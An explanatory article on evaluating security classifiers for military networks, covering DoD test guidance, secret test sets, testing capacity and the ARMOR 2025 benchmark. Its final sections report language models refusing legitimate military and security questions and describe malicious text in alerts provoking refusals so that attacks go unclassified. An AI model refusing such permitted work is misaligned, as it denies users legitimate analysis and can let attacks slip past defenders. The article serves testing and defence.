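Armed forces, like banks, use security classifiers to find intruders, but in defence a classifier's mistakes can lead to deaths. A missed attack can leave an adversary inside a network that directs supplies or weapons. A false alarm can also be dangerous if a system acts on it, for example by disconnecting a command post during an operation.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes two errors in automated air defence that would count as false positives in a classifier. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and a later inquiry found that operators had no way to question the sensor readings.

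The cost of a false alarm also changes with the situation. Suppose a missed intrusion costs 100 units and disconnecting a healthy machine normally costs 1. The cost rule favours disconnecting if the chance of an intrusion is above 1 / 101, or about 1 percent. If an operation depends on that machine and disconnecting it costs 50, the threshold rises to 50 / 150, or about 33 percent. A test at the 1 percent threshold would not measure the classifier's errors at the 33 percent threshold.

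### Closed networks and adaptive opponents

Classified data cannot go to an ordinary cloud service, so a classifier that reads it has to run inside a closed network. Ships, vehicles and field headquarters also have limited electricity, cooling and computing power. Both constraints favour small local models, which already appeal to other organisations for their privacy and low cost.

However, closed networks no longer rule out large models. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had authorised only one company to supply leading AI models on its most highly classified networks, and raised that number to eight on 1 May 2026. The argument for small models is now strongest where equipment or connections are limited, or where the volume of logs makes a large model too expensive.

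The same secrecy makes any model harder to test. A vendor may not be able to examine the cases its detector got wrong, and outside researchers can't check the labels or repeat the test. There are also few known attacks on military networks, and the records may be classified at different levels of secrecy. Developers can add data from public or staged attacks, but small detectors often do badly on data from new sources.

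A capable adversary also makes average results less informative. Suppose a classifier always catches 99 of 100 attack methods and always misses the other. Its recall is 99 percent if all the methods are equally common, but zero against an adversary who discovers the one that works and uses nothing else.

Retraining a classifier on new attacks can help, but the retrained version may take a long time to reach the network. According to Kane and Chaudhry, certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If every retrained version needed a full review, a classifier could be more than a year out of date by the time it was deployed.

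### What the US guidebook recommends

The most detailed US advice is in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) published in February 2025 for government teams that test systems during development. This first edition mainly covers machine learning and leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions.

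The guidebook illustrates the weakness of accuracy as a metric with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Such a model would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. The department also warns against relying on F1, because commanders rarely consider precision and recall equally important.

Another example is a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will heavily penalise missed attacks, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. The department advises testers to find out what the developers optimised for and what the contractor is paid for. It also suggests training several versions with different penalties for each kind of error, so that commanders can see the trade-offs. The same approach would suit a security classifier, because its developers are unlikely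 to know how much disruption a unit can tolerate.

The department distinguishes between verifying and validating test data. Verification checks that the data are correct, properly labelled and free from tampering. Validation checks that they suit the mission, including that they cover the full range of conditions and are "statistically representative". For example, perfectly labelled traffic from an office network could pass verification but fail validation for a classifier on a warship.

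When attacks are rare, a single test set can't easily be representative and also cover many kinds of attack. Testers can measure the false positive rate on a representative set and recall on a varied one, then calculate precision for a plausible base rate.

Adding artificial attacks to the training data can cause errors. The guidebook mentions "giraffing", in which an image model reports giraffes that aren't there because its training pictures contained too many of them. A security classifier trained mostly on attacks could flag harmless logs as attacks. The department suggests checking artificial data by comparing its statistical structure with that of real data. A large difference is a warning sign, but a close match is weaker evidence that the artificial data is suitable, because nobody knows in advance which patterns the model will rely on.

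The department also wants separate evidence about average and worst-case performance. Small changes in input can cause large changes in a model's output, and failures may be scattered among cases that the model handles well. Testers therefore need to search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. This approach suits security classifiers because attackers also search for failures.

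Frameworks issued by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2024 recommend realistic testing from early in development, because a model trained on unrepresentative data can appear to work if the test data are unrepresentative in the same way. They also recommend assessing training with ordinary service members instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. For a triage tool, that would mean testing with the analysts who will use it, at their normal workload.

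### When the correct answers are missing

The guidebook gives little advice on measuring errors without ground truth. In a passage about clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups), the Department of Defense suggests establishing the correct answers for a small sample and counting the errors there. It also suggests trying the method on a similar problem with known answers.

Security classifiers can be tested on a small random sample of cases or on a similar problem. A small random sample contains enough attacks for a useful test only where attacks are common, as they can be among pre-filtered alerts. Results on a similar problem are useful only if the model makes similar errors on both problems.

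For systems already in use, the department recommends comparing recent inputs with the data used in development. This needs no labels and can reveal that a network has changed. It is much less likely to reveal a new attack method, because 100 unusual events among a million barely affect the overall statistics.

Another safeguard is to pair the model with a simpler, more dependable system and switch to it when the model seems unreliable. For a security classifier, the backup might be a set of fixed detection rules. The department cautions that the switching mechanism needs testing too. If it relied on the classifier's own confidence score, it could fail to switch when the classifier misses an attack, because some detectors label the attacks they miss as harmless with near-certain confidence.

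Department policy requires teams to check models and their data, and to obtain formal approval for a specific use. But when the guidebook came out, the department had issued no official guidance on meeting the data requirement, and the armed services had published no procedures for machine-learning models.

### Secret test sets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, has stricter rules for operational testing, the stage at which testers assess a system under realistic conditions. It distinguishes four sets of data:

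| Data | Purpose | Developers have access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the finished model | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Assess the model on cases kept from its developers | No |

The independent set must share no cases with the others. It must also reflect realistic operations, allow for faulty inputs and include examples unlike the training data. These rules address leaked answers and test cases that closely resemble the training data, two weaknesses of many public benchmarks.

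The manual does not apply to generative AI. As with the US guidance for banks, it appears to cover a small classifier that outputs only a score, but it does not cover a prompted general model doing the same job.

A test set can be overused even if it is kept secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 90 percent and independent errors. On a secret set of 100 attacks, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one version scores 95 percent or higher. If the developer delivers the best-scoring version, the test will have overstated its recall, even though the developer never saw the answers. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which would help if testers reserved new cases for testing the final version.

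Wrong labels are also harder to find when a dataset is secret. Engelen and colleagues could correct CIC-IDS2017 because its raw traffic was public. Only people with clearance can audit a classified dataset, and they may work for the organisation that created the labels. A separate cleared team could check a random sample and publish the share of wrong labels without releasing any cases. Publishing recall for each type of attack would be riskier, because adversaries would learn which attacks the classifier is most likely to miss.

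### Testing against cyberattacks

Attackers may also target a military security classifier, since they may write some of the text it reads. The AI guidebook leaves security risks specific to AI to a separate guidebook on cyber testing. The third version of that guidebook came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information centre.

The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) followed in February 2026 and sets policy and procedures for cyber testing during development. It requires testing throughout a system's life, including after updates, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026). The tests assess how well a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from cyber events.

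The manual also formalises the use of cyber ranges, which are isolated networks where testers can stage attacks. As with other staged attacks, the labels are reliable but the surrounding traffic is artificial, so a range is better for measuring recall on known attacks than for predicting false alarms on a working network.

### The Pentagon's capacity to test

These rules help only if someone has the time and skill to apply them. The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote the 2024 manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half and allowed seven days to make the change. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

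In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director, Carroll Quade, writes that the office has maintained its objectivity and independence. Quade also announces an overhaul of test policies and manuals, so the 2024 rules may change. The office plans to use more data from contractors' own tests and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could save time and uncover faults earlier. It could also weaken the evidence if contractors choose the test cases, because an independent test set loses its value when contractors have access to it.

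The time available for testing has shrunk. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and it created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Labelling the 30,000 harmless cases needed to support a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would occupy about 15 analysts full-time for those 30 days. Testers who already had a secret set of labelled cases could run each new model on it within days, provided the cases were still realistic.

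Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no such independent testing infrastructure and relies on vendors' benchmarks. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI oversight committee, but none existed by August, although their deadlines had passed. Kane and Chaudhry argue for more funding for independent testing, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The missed deadlines are easier to verify than their broader judgement that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to evaluate generative AI.

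Public results can also be old. According to the article, the latest public test data for Maven, a system that helps the military find targets, date from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Outsiders can't tell whether it has since caught up. The figures also don't separate missed objects from false detections, and they don't measure how well a model finds intruders in network logs.

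### Refusals in ARMOR 2025

Outside researchers can still build tests from public military documents. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts about the law of war, rules for using force and professional ethics. Three language models drafted the questions, and people checked that the source text supported each answer. The team tested 21 commercial and open models, focusing on lightweight ones because military equipment may need fast responses without relying on a distant data centre.

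One aim of the test was to find out whether safety training for civilian use makes models refuse legitimate military questions. It sometimes does, but refusals were rare in this test. The 21 models refused about 3 in 1,000 questions overall, and only six refused any. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, with 9 questions (1.7 percent), followed by DeepSeek R1 with 7, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B with 6 each, Claude 3.5 Haiku with 3 and Llama 4 17B with 2.

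Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. Qwen 3 Next failed to answer about 18 percent of the questions correctly, and only about a tenth of those failures were refusals. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that refusal was not the main problem, but note that it tended to occur on serious subjects, such as when troops may use force.

The refusal count is also uncertain, because any response other than A, B or C counted as a refusal, which could include formatting mistakes. The paper describes DeepSeek R1's refusals as covering nine subject categories, which is impossible with seven questions that each belong to one category. Ordinary military text might cause more refusals, though, because the researchers screened the questions to avoid violence.

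*ARMOR 2025* does not test attack detection. SIABench provides more direct evidence, because GPT-5 initially rejected some of its security investigations as policy violations. If a triage model refused 1.7 percent of 10,000 alerts, 170 would have no verdict. If malicious text triggered the refusals and the set contained 100 attacks, all 100 could be among those 170 alerts. Software that treats a missing verdict as "benign" would miss every attack the model refused to classify. Testers therefore need to count refusals separately for attacks and harmless alerts.
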